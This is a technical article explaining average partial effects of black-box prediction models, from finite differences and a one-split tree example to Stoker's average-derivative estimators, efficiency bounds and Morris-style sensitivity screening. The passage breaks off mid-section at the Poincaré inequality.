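# Average partial effects: how a black-box model's predictions change when its input features change slightly

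## What an average partial effect is

An average partial effect measures how much an outcome, or a model's prediction of it, changes on average across a population when one input feature changes slightly. In a linear regression of rent on floor area, it is the coefficient, because each extra square metre adds the same amount to the predicted rent of every flat. Most modern prediction models have no such coefficient. An extra square metre may add a lot to the predicted rent of a studio and almost nothing to that of a large house, and the average partial effect is the mean of these slopes. Statisticians also call it the average derivative, and applied researchers the average marginal effect. Econometricians, psychologists and medical researchers have long used it to interpret non-linear regressions, as Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues note in *fmeffects* (2023). More recently, researchers have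 applied it to machine-learning models that have no readable formula.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside scrutiny of AI companies, defines black-box access as the ability to query a system and analyse its outputs without seeing its weights or architecture. The fitted model $\hat f$ is the prediction function that training produced. It takes a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_p)$ and returns a number, such as a price or the probability of one class. A user can query $\hat f$ on any list of features, including a real case with one entry changed, and this is all that measuring a partial effect requires.

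### Moving one feature

The partial effect of feature $j$ at an input $x$ is the change in the function's value when $x_j$ moves and all the other features, written $x_{-j}$, stay where they are, per unit of movement. For a smooth function the usual version is the derivative:

$$\frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial x_j}(x) = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{\hat f(x_j + h,\, x_{-j}) - \hat f(x)}{h}$$

Queries alone cannot reach the limit. What a user can do is choose a step $h$, query the model at the original input and at the moved one, and subtract:

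$$\Delta_{j,h}\hat f(x) = \hat f(x_j + h,\, x_{-j}) - \hat f(x)$$

This is a forward difference, a finite difference in which the feature moves in one direction only. Dividing it by $h$ gives a partial effect per unit. A central difference is the prediction at $x_j + h$ minus the prediction at $x_j - h$, divided by $2h$. For the same small step, it is usually closer to the derivative of a smooth function.

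The derivative and the divided difference are equal on a straight line, whatever the step, but they usually differ on a curve. For example, the derivative of $\hat f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 0.5$ is 1, but moving a full unit, to 1.5, raises the prediction from 0.25 to 2.25, a change of 2. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, object to derivatives for this reason. People tend to read a derivative as the effect of a one-unit change, which means following the tangent a whole unit away from the point where it touches the curve. They recommend undivided forward differences, because a forward difference is the exact change in prediction for any function. That seems right, but it is exact only for the step used to compute it. For $x^2$ at 0.5, a step of 1 changes the prediction by 2, while a step of one half changes it by 0.75, which is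 less than half as much.

### Averaging over inputs

The partial effect differs from input to input, so the next move is to average it over the distribution of inputs $X$. The derivative and the finite difference each have an average:

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial x_j}(X)\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{h}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\hat f(X_j + h,\, X_{-j}) - \hat f(X)\right]$$

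In practice the user has a sample of $n$ inputs, and the mean over the sample stands in for the expectation:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\hat f\big(x_j^{(i)} + h,\, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big) - \hat f\big(x^{(i)}\big)}{h}$$

An average partial effect is measured in units of the outcome per unit of the feature, such as pounds per bedroom or percentage points of risk per kilogram. Converting a body-weight column from kilograms to grams therefore makes the effect per unit a thousand times smaller, and a step of 1 must become a step of 1,000 to represent the same change in weight.

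marginaleffects' *Machine learning*, a chapter in the guide to a statistical software package, gives a worked case. The model is a set of boosted trees (many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors of those before it) that predicts the price of Airbnb rentals in London. Adding two bedrooms to every one of 52,717 listings, with all else fixed, raises the predicted price by £23.30 on average, or £11.65 per bedroom. The per-bedroom figure is a mean over a two-bedroom step, and the first extra bedroom alone might add more or less. The chapter also moves two features together. One more bedroom plus wireless internet, for a unit that lacked it, adds £15.80. No single unit exists to divide that number by, so for joint movements the undivided difference is the natural thing to report.

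Wireless internet is a yes/no feature, and a yes/no feature has no derivative, since nothing lies between no and yes. The step is the switch itself:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\hat f\big(1,\, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big) - \hat f\big(0,\, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big)\right]$$

This average includes every input, whatever its original value. Löwe and colleagues prefer a variant that changes only the inputs that lack the chosen value. In their example, a model of daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., they switch each dry day to rain and leave out rainy days, which need no change. The two averages can differ. If rain lowers predicted rentals more on warm days and the dry days were mostly warm, the average over dry days shows a larger drop than the average over all days.

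Estimating an average partial effect takes two queries per input and feature, or 105,434 queries for the bedrooms in London. Forward differences can reuse the prediction at the unmoved input for every feature, so $p$ features take $n(p+1)$ queries instead of $2np$. Central differences don't use that prediction, so they still take $2np$ queries.

Because the sample is finite, the average has a sampling error. For a fixed model, its standard error is the standard deviation of the $n$ separate effects divided by $\sqrt n$. Scholbeck and colleagues use this to build confidence intervals. In a subgroup of 113 Boston census tracts, they find that one more room per dwelling raises the predicted median house value by an average of \$6,790, and the standard deviation of the effects is 31 per cent of that mean. The standard error is then about \$200, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly \$6,400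 to \$7,200. This interval is probably a little too narrow, because an algorithm picked out the subgroup for having similar effects. Effects can differ between inputs even when the standard error is small, and large effects of opposite sign can cancel to give an average near zero.

The user also has to choose which inputs to average over. *FormulaCompiler.jl and Margins.jl* (2026), a description of two software packages, distinguishes the average over a population from the effect at a single profile, such as an artificial case with every feature at its mean. The choice makes no difference in a linear model without interactions, but it can matter a great deal in other models. Suppose a model predicts a probability through the S-shaped logistic curve $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and half the inputs are at $x=-3$ and half at $x=3$. The curve's slope is 0.045 at both points, so the average partial effect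 is also 0.045. At the mean input, $x=0$, the slope is 0.25, although no actual input is there. Gotthardt and Steglich (2026), in *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*, face the same choice with a model of how friendship networks change. They can average over the networks that researchers observed, or over the unobserved decision situations that the model simulates between observations.

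### The fitted model and the regression function

All of these numbers describe the fitted model $\hat f$, which approximates the regression function $f(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, the true average outcome $Y$ at given feature values. The regression function also has an average partial effect, and statisticians usually mean this one. Klyne and Shah (2023), in *Average Partial Effect Estimation Using Double Machine Learning*, define it as the expected derivative of $f$ with respect to the feature of interest. If $f$ has the form $\theta x + g(z)$, linear in the feature of interest and arbitrary in the others, the average partial effect is $\theta$, so it generalises a regression coefficient. For a yes/no feature, the counterpart is the average of $f(1, z) - f(0, z)$.

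Which target matters depends on who is asking. An auditor who wants to know how a bank's credit model responds to income cares about $\hat f$, however badly it describes real borrowers. A medical researcher who wants to know how disease risk varies with weight cares about $f$. (Neither number is a causal effect without further assumptions.)

The auditor can query the model and average the results, but the researcher cannot query $f$. The data contain one noisy outcome for each case, and no second outcome for the same case with one feature changed. A plug-in estimate uses $\hat f$ in place of $f$, but Klyne and Shah warn that a model trained for accurate prediction can have arbitrarily bad slopes. For example, if the truth is $f(x) = x$ and the fitted model is $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, no prediction is off by more than 0.01, yet the model's derivative ranges from −9 to 11 where the true slope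 is 1. Averaging removes most of this ripple, but it does not remove slope errors that have the same sign across many inputs, so estimates of $f$'s average effect generally need a correction for plug-in bias.

More queries do not help with this. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, break down the error in a related quantity, the average prediction as a function of one feature. The part that comes from averaging over a finite sample of $n$ inputs shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Other parts come from the model's bias and from how the model would change if it were retrained on fresh data. In one of their simulations, with 1,250 data points and well-tuned boosted trees, the total variance for one feature was 0.0217, of which retraining accounted for 0.0209. Averaging over unlimited inputs would have removed about 4 per cent of the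 total. So a confidence interval like the one computed for the Boston tracts covers uncertainty about one fixed model, not about $f$. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) calls the uncertainty for a fixed model "model uncertainty" and uses "learner uncertainty" when the variation from refitting is included.

### A tree with one split

A small example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the true regression function is $f(x) = x$, with $x$ uniform on $[0, 1]$. Its slope is 1 everywhere, so its average partial effect is 1. Suppose the fitted model is a decision tree with a single split, which predicts 0 for inputs up to 0.5 and 1 for inputs above it.

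The tree's prediction is constant on each side of the split, so its derivative is 0 everywhere except at 0.5, where it does not exist. A random input has zero probability of being exactly 0.5, so the average derivative is 0, even though $x$ is the model's only feature and its predictions range from 0 to 1.

With a forward difference and a step of 0.1, the prediction changes only for inputs between 0.4 and 0.5, because the step carries them across the split. One input in ten lies in that range, and each of their predictions rises by 1. The average change is 0.1, and dividing by the step gives 1 per unit, which matches the true value.

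The step of 0.1 is not special. For any step $h$ up to 0.5, a share $h$ of the inputs crosses the split, and $h/h = 1$. The average stays at 1 however small the step becomes. At any single input other than 0.5, on the other hand, the difference drops to 0 as soon as the step is shorter than the distance to the split. Hence

$$\lim_{h \to 0} \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\hat f(X+h) - \hat f(X)}{h}\right] = 1 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\lim_{h \to 0} \frac{\hat f(X+h) - \hat f(X)}{h}\right] = 0$$

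The result is 1 if we average before shrinking the step and 0 if we shrink the step first. The divided difference is $1/h$ over a stretch of inputs of width $h$ and 0 elsewhere, so its average stays at 1 as the step $h$ shrinks. If we take the limit at each input first, the divided difference becomes 0 everywhere, so its average is 0. For a smooth function with bounded slopes, both orders give the same result.

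This problem has come up in several fields. *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows that, for functions that jump, an average of sampled derivatives does not converge to the slope of the averaged function, but an average of finite differences does. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, extends a derivative-based definition to trees by summing finite differences and then letting the increments shrink.

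A very small step gives the right average in theory but is nearly useless in practice. The table gives the tree's average partial effect for several step sizes, with its standard error for a sample of 1,000 inputs.

| Step | Share of inputs that cross the split | Average partial effect | Standard error, 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 3.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.31 |
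| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.02 |

The step of 0.0001 comes from the marginaleffects package, where *Slopes (aka Partial derivatives, Marginal Effects, or Trends)* gives the default as 0.0001 times the range of the feature. With 1,000 inputs, about nine samples in ten would contain no input close enough to the split to cross it, so the estimate would be 0. In the remaining samples it would be 10 or more. *Generalized Kernel Regularized Least Squares* (2022) describes software with a far smaller default, around 0.000000015 for a feature of this size. That default suits the smooth functions the software was written for, but on a tree the estimate would almost always be 0.

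The agreement with the truth is also partly luck. A tree that minimises squared error would predict the mean outcome on each side of the split, 0.25 and 0.75. The jump of 0.5 gives an average partial effect of 0.5 per unit for every step up to 0.5, which is half the true value. Querying the tree would not reveal the shortfall. *Regression Trees Know Calculus* (2024) instead scales the jump according to the width of the region that the split divides. For this tree, dividing by the distance between the midpoints of the two halves, which is also 0.5, would give 1. But that requires reading the splits inside the model, and the method is guaranteed to give accurate slopes only for deep trees with very small regions.

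The average partial effect therefore depends on the step, the input distribution and the target. The step determines which jumps and bends in the function an input can reach. With the derivative, an input reaches none of them, while a step of 0.8 covers so much of the range that many inputs end up beyond 1, where the model has seen no data. The input distribution determines how many inputs lie close to each jump. If the inputs to the original tree have a triangular density that peaks at 0.5, then 18 per cent of them lie between 0.4 and 0.5, and with the same step of 0.1 the tree's average partial effect is 1.8, while that of the regression function is still 1. The target matters because an average partial effect of 0.5 is correct for the squared-error tree but wrong for the relationship it was trained on.

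## Average slopes estimated from data, 1986 to 1993

Research on the average partial effect of the regression function began in econometrics, with a problem about regression coefficients. Suppose a person accepts a job offer when a weighted sum of the hourly wage and the commuting time, plus some unobserved personal taste, exceeds zero. The probability of accepting is then

$$f(x) = G(\beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p),$$

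where the shape of the curve $G$ depends on how tastes vary between people. This is a single-index model, meaning that the features affect the average outcome only through one weighted sum, the index. If tastes follow a normal distribution, $G$ is the normal S-curve and the model is a probit. But nobody observes tastes, and a wrong guess about their distribution can distort the estimated weights. Stoker (1984), in *Consistent Estimation of Scaled Coefficients*, a working paper that *Econometrica* published in 1986, shows how to estimate the weights when $G$ is unknown.

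Economists often need only the ratios between the weights. If a pound of hourly wage has weight 0.5 and a minute of commuting has weight −0.1, people need an extra 20 pence an hour to accept one more minute of commuting. The data cannot determine the overall scale of the weights, because doubling every weight and stretching $G$ to match leaves $f$ unchanged.

The average slopes supply these ratios. By the chain rule, the slope of $f$ in feature $j$ is $G'(\beta^\top x)\,\beta_j$, so

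$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(X)\right] = \gamma\,\beta_j, \qquad \gamma = \mathbb{E}\big[G'(\beta^\top X)\big].$$

The factor $\gamma$ is the same for every feature, so the average slopes are proportional to the weights. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, the average slopes for wage and commuting time are 0.1 and −0.02. The method fails if $\gamma$ is zero. For example, if $G(z) = z^2$ and the index is spread symmetrically around zero, every average slope is zero whatever the weights are. The method also fails if the features affect the spread of tastes other than through the index, because the average outcome then depends on more than the index.

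Average slopes are also useful without an index. Powell, Stock and Stoker (1986), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Weighted Average Derivatives*, treat them as a summary of a feature's typical effect, whether or not $f$ is linear.

### Stoker's identity

Because a researcher cannot query $f$, Stoker moves the derivative from $f$ to the density of the features, which the researcher can estimate from a sample of them.

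Take a single feature with density $q$ on an interval from $a$ to $b$. Integration by parts turns the average slope into

$$\int_a^b f'(x)\,q(x)\,dx = f(b)\,q(b) - f(a)\,q(a) - \int_a^b f(x)\,q'(x)\,dx.$$

Assume that the density is zero at both ends, so that the two boundary terms vanish. In the remaining integral, write $q'(x)$ as $s(x)\,q(x)$, where $s(x) = q'(x)/q(x)$ is the derivative of $\log q(x)$, the score function. The integral is now an expectation:

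$$\mathbb{E}[f'(X)] = -\int_a^b f(x)\,s(x)\,q(x)\,dx = -\mathbb{E}[f(X)\,s(X)].$$

Since $f(X)$ is the average outcome at $X$, the observed outcome $Y$ can take its place inside the expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(X)] = -\mathbb{E}[Y\,s(X)].$$

With several features, the same steps apply to $x_j$ with the others held fixed, followed by an average over those other features. The score becomes $s_j(x) = \partial \log q(x_j \mid x_{-j})/\partial x_j$. Stoker includes the minus sign in the definition of the score, so it does not appear in his version. The score averages to zero, so the right-hand side also equals minus the covariance between the outcome and the score.

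Stoker explains the identity with a thought experiment in which the feature increases by a small amount $t$ for everyone. The average outcome then changes at the rate $\mathbb{E}[f'(X)]$. The shifted population has density $q(x-t)$, which is approximately $q(x)\,(1 - t\,s(x))$, so the researcher can compute the same change by reweighting the observed outcomes by $1 - t\,s(x)$. The reweighted average changes at the rate $-\mathbb{E}[Y s(X)]$, so the two rates are equal.

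The identity can fail when the boundary condition does not hold. In the earlier example of a tree with one split, $x$ was uniform on $[0,1]$ and the regression function was $f(x) = x$. A uniform density is flat, so its score is zero everywhere and the identity would give an average slope of 0. The true value is 1, and the difference is the boundary term $f(1)q(1) - f(0)q(0)$. Under the triangular density from the same example, which falls to zero at both ends, the identity correctly gives 1. Klyne and Shah also note that when a feature's density stops abruptly at the edge of a bounded range, no estimator of the average slope can reach the usual square-root-of-$n$ accuracy.

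A yes/no feature has no density to differentiate, so Stoker's method gives no weight for it. The method can still hold such features fixed while it estimates the weights of the continuous ones.

### Normal features and ordinary regression

If the feature is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its log density is $-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, and its score is $-(x-\mu)/\sigma^2$. Stoker's identity then reads

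$$\mathbb{E}[f'(X)] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y(X-\mu)]}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)},$$

which is the slope of the ordinary least-squares line. It holds however curved $f$ is. If $X$ is standard normal and $f(x) = x^3$, for instance, the average slope is $3\,\mathbb{E}[X^2] = 3$, and the covariance is $\mathbb{E}[X^4] = 3$. The result carries over to several jointly normal features. An economist with such features could therefore fit a straight line to yes/no job decisions and read off the correct ratios of the weights, without knowing anything about the distribution of tastes.

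Only the normal distribution has a linear score, so the equality fails for other features. Suppose a feature has the right-skewed density $\tfrac12 x^2 e^{-x}$ for positive $x$, and $f(x) = x^2$. The mean of the feature is 3, so the average slope is 6, but the regression slope is 8 because least squares gives heavy weight to the long right tail, where the curve is steep. The score is $2/x - 1$, so the identity gives the correct average slope, $-\mathbb{E}[X^2(2/X - 1)] = -6 + 12 = 6$.

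Ordinary regression can sometimes recover the ratios of the weights even when it gets the average slopes wrong. Stoker cites a condition, due to Paul Ruud and others, under which this works. The average of each feature, given the index, must be a linear function of the index. Elliptically symmetric distributions, which include the normal and some distributions with heavier tails, meet this condition, but skewed features generally don't.

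### Dividing by an estimated density

For other distributions, the researcher has to estimate the score. Stoker worked out the accuracy of his estimator when the density belongs to a known family with a few unknown parameters, but left open whether a density estimated without such a family would work. In *Investigating Smooth Multiple Regression by the Method of Average Derivatives*, Härdle and Stoker (1987) estimated the density without assuming a family. Their method recovers the weights, up to scale, without specifying $G$.

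A kernel density estimate puts a small bump on each data point and averages the bumps:

$$\hat q(x) = \frac{1}{n h^p}\sum_{i=1}^n K\!\left(\frac{x - x^{(i)}}{h}\right).$$

Here $K$ is the shape of the bump and $h$, the bandwidth, is its width. Differentiating the bumps gives an estimate of the density's derivative, and dividing that by $\hat q$ gives an estimated score $\hat s_j$. The division is the weak point. Where few data points lie, $\hat q$ is close to zero, and a small error in it can produce an enormous score. Härdle and Stoker's estimator therefore discards the points whose estimated density is below a threshold $b$:

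$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\ \hat q(x^{(i)})\, \ge\, b} y^{(i)}\,\hat s_j\big(x^{(i)}\big).$$

A higher threshold reduces the variance of the estimate but adds bias, even when the score is known exactly. For the triangular density, the score near the left edge is $1/x$ and its mean square is infinite, so without a threshold the average of outcomes times scores has infinite variance. A threshold of 0.2, one tenth of the peak density, discards only 1 per cent of the inputs and reduces the mean squared score to about 18. But for $f(x) = x$ the estimate then centres on 0.81 instead of 1, because the discarded points had the largest scores. With a threshold of 0.02 the estimate centres on 0.98, but the mean squared score doubles to about 37. The threshold therefore has to shrink as the sample grows, and the right rate is hard to judge from a single dataset.

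### Weighting by the density

Powell, Stock and Stoker (1989), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Index Coefficients*, removed the division altogether. In a single-index model every slope is proportional to $\beta_j$, so any weighted average of the slopes is proportional to it too, provided the common factor is not zero. They chose the density itself as the weight. The integral then contains $q^2$, whose derivative is $2qq'$, and for a single feature integration by parts gives

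$$\mathbb{E}[q(X)f'(X)] = \int f'(x)\,q(x)^2\,dx = -2\int f(x)\,q'(x)\,q(x)\,dx = -2\,\mathbb{E}[Y\,q'(X)].$$

One factor of $q$ turns the integral into an expectation, and the other has become $q'$, so the formula no longer divides by a density. Sparse regions, where the score is most erratic, now contribute almost nothing.

Weighting by density gives a different average. For the skewed feature above, with $f(x) = x^2$, the density-weighted average slope is 5 after division by the mean weight, compared with 6 for the unweighted average and 8 for the regression slope. The difference is harmless when only the ratios of the features' weights are needed, but it matters to someone who wants the typical effect in the population. Researchers returned to the choice of weighting from 2019.

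To estimate the weighted average, Powell and colleagues replace $q'$ at each data point with a kernel estimate built from the other $n-1$ points:

$$\hat\delta_j = -\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y^{(i)}\,\frac{\partial \hat q_{-i}}{\partial x_j}\big(x^{(i)}\big).$$

They show that this is a weighted combination of the raw slopes between all pairs of cases, where each slope is the difference in outcome divided by the difference in feature $j$. Pairs that lie far apart get little weight.

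The average slope can be estimated more accurately than the slope at a single point. A kernel estimate at one point relies on roughly $nh^p$ neighbours, and $h$ has to shrink to remove bias, so its error falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. Much of this error averages out over many points, because each case serves as a neighbour in many of the local estimates. Powell and colleagues prove that if $nh^{p+2}$ grows without limit, the sum over pairs behaves like an ordinary average of $n$ independent terms, whose standard error is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$.

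The bias has to fall faster than $1/\sqrt n$ as well. With an ordinary bell-shaped bump, the bias is proportional to $h^2$, so $nh^4$ must go to zero. But with two features the variance condition requires $nh^4$ to go to infinity, so no bandwidth works. Powell and colleagues solve this by using bumps that are negative in places, chosen so that the leading bias terms cancel. For two features the bias then falls like $h^3$, and any bandwidth that shrinks faster than $n^{-1/6}$ but more slowly than $n^{-1/4}$ works. Quadrupling the data then halves the standard error for any number of features, but the assumptions become more demanding as the number of features grows. With ten features, the theorem requires the density to have derivatives up to the eighth order.

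### A simulation with 50 cases

Powell and colleagues tested the method on simulated samples of 50 cases with two features, one skewed and one normal, whose true weights were both 1. The outcome was either the index plus noise or just whether that sum was positive. The spread of the noise either stayed constant or grew with the index. They ran each of the four designs 400 times and rescaled each pair of estimated weights so that their absolute values summed to 2.

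The table shows the better of their two estimators, which they call the instrumental variables version. With one feature, it divides the density-weighted estimate by the value the same formula gives when the feature replaces the outcome, which puts the result on the scale of a regression coefficient. Each cell gives the figures for the skewed feature, then those for the normal one.

| Design | Density-weighted: mean | Density-weighted: root-mean-squared error | Least squares: mean | Least squares: root-mean-squared error |
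|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full outcome, constant noise | 1.01, 0.96 | 0.36, 0.43 | 1.01, 0.98 | 0.29, 0.32 |
| Yes/no outcome, constant noise | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.44, 0.52 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.37, 0.37 |
| Full outcome, growing noise | 0.98, 0.92 | 0.41, 0.54 | 0.85, 0.67 | 0.65, 0.99 |
| Yes/no outcome, growing noise | 1.06, 0.90 | 0.38, 0.45 | 1.15, 0.82 | 0.42, 0.47 |

Least squares was more precise when the noise was constant. When the noise grew with the index, its average estimates were further from 1. A probit did no better on the yes/no outcome, with means of 1.17 and 0.81. The density-weighted estimates averaged fairly close to 1 in every case, but they were very noisy, with typical errors of around 0.4 on a weight of 1. The simulation is therefore better evidence of low bias than of practical precision.

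The bumps with negative parts, which the theory requires, did not consistently reduce bias in samples this small, and they usually increased the spread of the estimates. The version without the rescaling step was clearly biased, with means of 1.11 and 0.86 even in the easiest design. A likely reason, given in *Smoothing Bias in Density Derivative Estimation* (Stoker, 1993), is that kernel smoothing systematically shrinks estimated density derivatives and scores towards zero. For example, if a standard normal feature is smoothed with a normal bump of bandwidth 1, the bandwidth in the simulation, the smoothed density has variance 2 and its score is half the true one. The rescaling divides by a quantity that has shrunk similarly, so much of the bias cancels.

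Bandwidth choice has remained a concern. Cattaneo, Crump and Jansson (2008), in *Small Bandwidth Asymptotics for Density-Weighted Average Derivatives*, proposed new standard errors for the same estimator.

### The efficiency bound

How accurate could any such estimator be? Stoker and Newey (1993), in *Efficiency of Weighted Average Derivative Estimators and Index Models*, derived the efficiency bound, the smallest large-sample variance that a well-behaved estimator can have without assuming a formula for $f$ or for the density. For the unweighted average slope $\theta$, Klyne and Shah write it in terms of

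$$\psi(x,y) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x) - s_j(x)\,\big(y - f(x)\big) - \theta.$$

The bound on the variance of an estimate from $n$ cases is $V/n$, where $V$ is the variance of $\psi$. The noise $y - f(x)$ averages to zero at every $x$, so $V$ splits into two parts:

$$V = \mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(X)\right) + \mathbb{E}\big[s_j(X)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big].$$

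The variance of the slopes across the population would remain even if the researcher knew $f$ exactly, because the slopes would still be averaged over a sample of inputs. The other term is the noise in the outcomes multiplied by the squared score, and it is large when the other features nearly determine feature $j$. If two features are jointly normal with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, the mean squared score is about 10, compared with 1 for uncorrelated features, so the noise term is about ten times as large.

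In the cubic example, with a standard normal feature, $f(x) = x^3$ and noise of variance 1, the bound is $V = 18 + 1 = 19$. The ordinary regression slope estimates the correct value, 3, but its large-sample variance is $43/n$, so regression needs more than twice as much data as an efficient estimator for the same precision.

Stoker and Newey also derive a bound for index models, where an estimator can also use the single-index form, and discuss how to combine estimators with different weightings to come close to the bound. Since 2018, the expression $\psi$ has been the basis of doubly robust estimates, which use it to correct machine-learned regressions.

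### Scores with many features

Estimating the unweighted average slope through Stoker's identity, or through a correction based on $\psi$, still requires the score of one feature given all the others. This score becomes very hard to estimate as the number of features grows. Suppose the features are independent and uniform, and a window covers 20 per cent of the range of each one. The window holds a fifth of the data when there is one feature, but only about one case in ten million when there are ten. In Powell and colleagues' simulations, even adding a third feature with a true weight of zero increased both the spread of all the estimates and the bias of the rescaled ones.

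Wibisono, Wu and Yang (2024), in *Optimal score estimation via empirical Bayes smoothing*, measured the difficulty. Their estimator is close to Härdle and Stoker's, but instead of discarding sparse points it puts a floor under the density in the denominator. They consider distributions whose tails are no heavier than a normal's and whose scores are smooth to degree $\alpha$, meaning that a move of length $r$ changes the score by at most a constant times $r^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Klyne and Shah quote the result as a lower bound on the error that the estimator also attains, up to logarithmic factors. For $p$ features in total, the expected squared error in the worst case is of order

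$$n^{-\frac{2\alpha}{p + 2 + 2\alpha}}.$$

Wibisono and colleagues prove the lower bound only for $\alpha = 1$, where the exponent is $-2/(p+4)$, and expect the same argument to cover rougher scores. At $\alpha = 1$, ignoring constants, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 300 times as much data with one feature, 1,000 times as much with two, and ten million times as much with ten. For an ordinary average, ten times as much data is enough. (The constants may themselves change with $p$, and the paper leaves a rigorous treatment of that as an open question.)

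The density-weighted estimator seems to avoid this, since its standard error falls like $1/\sqrt n$ for any number of features, but it does so partly by assuming much more smoothness. Wibisono and colleagues point out that the classical rate for estimating the first derivative of a density with only two derivatives is also $n^{-2/(p+4)}$.

The lower bound applies to the hardest distributions in a very broad class, and the task can be much easier when the features have some structure. If the features follow a mixture of normal distributions with equal spread and centres in a bounded region, existing methods estimate the score with a squared error that falls almost as fast as $1/n$.

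## Averages of finite differences, from 1991

When an engineer studies a computer simulation, the function $f$ of interest is the simulation itself. The engineer can run it at any inputs, change one input and run it again, so Stoker's problem does not arise. But a simulation of a river or a chemical reaction can be slow and may have hundreds of inputs, so engineers needed to learn as much as possible from a few runs. Applied statisticians and machine-learning researchers later averaged the same kind of finite difference to interpret fitted models.

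### Elementary effects

*Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (Morris, 1991) proposes experiments that find the important inputs of a simulation in few runs. Each input is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and takes only a few evenly spaced levels. The elementary effect of an input at a point is the forward difference from the first section divided by the step size. The step is large. With four levels, it is usually two thirds of the range, so an input moves from 0 to 2/3 or from 1/3 to 1.

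Each experiment follows a trajectory that starts at a random grid point and changes each input once, one at a time in random order, leaving it at its new value. With $p$ inputs, this takes $p+1$ runs and gives one elementary effect per input. Repeating it from $r$ starting points takes $r(p+1)$ runs, which is 210 for 20 inputs and 10 trajectories. Computing each effect from a separate pair of runs would take 400.

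Morris summarises the $r$ elementary effects of each input by their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean is an average partial effect for inputs spread evenly over the grid. A large $\sigma$ means the effect varies across the grid, either because $f$ curves in that input or because the input interacts with others. It does not distinguish between these two causes.

The mean $\mu$ can be close to zero for an important input if raising that input increases the output in half of the cases and reduces it in the other half. A user can spot this by reading $\mu$ together with $\sigma$, but that is laborious for a simulation with many inputs and outputs. In *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (2007), Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli instead rank the inputs by $\mu^*$, the mean of the absolute values of the effects. The user can calculate $\mu$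 and $\mu^*$ from the same runs and compare them. If they are equal in size, every effect has the same sign. If $\mu$ is small and $\mu^*$ is large, some effects are positive and others negative. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli also generate 500 to 1,000 trajectories before running the simulation, and then run only the 10 or so that lie furthest apart, which covers the input space better.

Absolute values also allow several inputs to move together as a group, some up and some down. Campolongo and colleagues tested this on a function with nine inputs in three groups. When one group held all the important inputs, the groups' $\mu^*$ values were 7.9, 1.1 and 0.7, while their shares of the output's variance were 0.995, 0.010 and 0.001. $\mu^*$ ranked the groups correctly but made the minor ones look more important than they are, partly because variance grows with the square of an effect.

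The method is still in use. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, applied elementary effects and six other methods to simulations of river flow, water quality and crop growth. The methods mostly ranked the inputs similarly, and the choice of range for each input was particularly critical for all of them. The range serves the same purpose as the input distribution in an average partial effect.

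### Squared slopes and shares of variance

A step of two thirds of the range can jump over whatever happens in between. If $f$ goes through one full cycle every two thirds of the range, as $\sin(3\pi x)$ does, then all its elementary effects at four levels are exactly zero. Derivative-based sensitivity measures avoid this by using tiny steps at random points of the whole input space. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, survey them. Three of the measures matter here:

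$$w_j = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(X)\right], \qquad \mu_j^* = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(X)\right|, \qquad \nu_j = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(X)\right)^{2}\right].$$

The quantity $w_j$ is the average partial effect, $\mu_j^*$ is the limit of Campolongo and colleagues' measure as the step size goes to zero, and $\nu_j$ is the mean squared slope. Kucherenko and Iooss consider $\nu_j$ the most useful in practice, because it puts an upper bound on how much of the output's variation the input can explain.

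Sobol' indices measure that share of variation. For independent inputs, let $V$ be the variance of the output. The total Sobol' index of input $j$ is

$$S_j^{\text{tot}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{-j})\big]}{V}.$$

The total index of $x_j$ is the variance that remains when every other input is fixed, averaged over the values of those inputs and divided by $V$. It includes the interactions of $x_j$ with other inputs. Each interaction counts once for every input involved, so the total indices can add up to more than 1. An input with a total index close to zero has almost no influence anywhere, so the engineer can fix it at any value in its range.

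For an input that is uniform on $[a,b]$, the inequality is

$$S_j^{\text{tot}} \le \frac{(b-a)^2}{\pi^2}\cdot\frac{\nu_j}{V}.$$

It follows from a fact about curves. Fix the other inputs and subtract from $f$ its average over $x_j$. This leaves a function $u$ of $x_j$ that has mean zero and the same slope as $f$. Such a function can get far from zero only if it is steep somewhere. The Poincaré inequality makes this precise:

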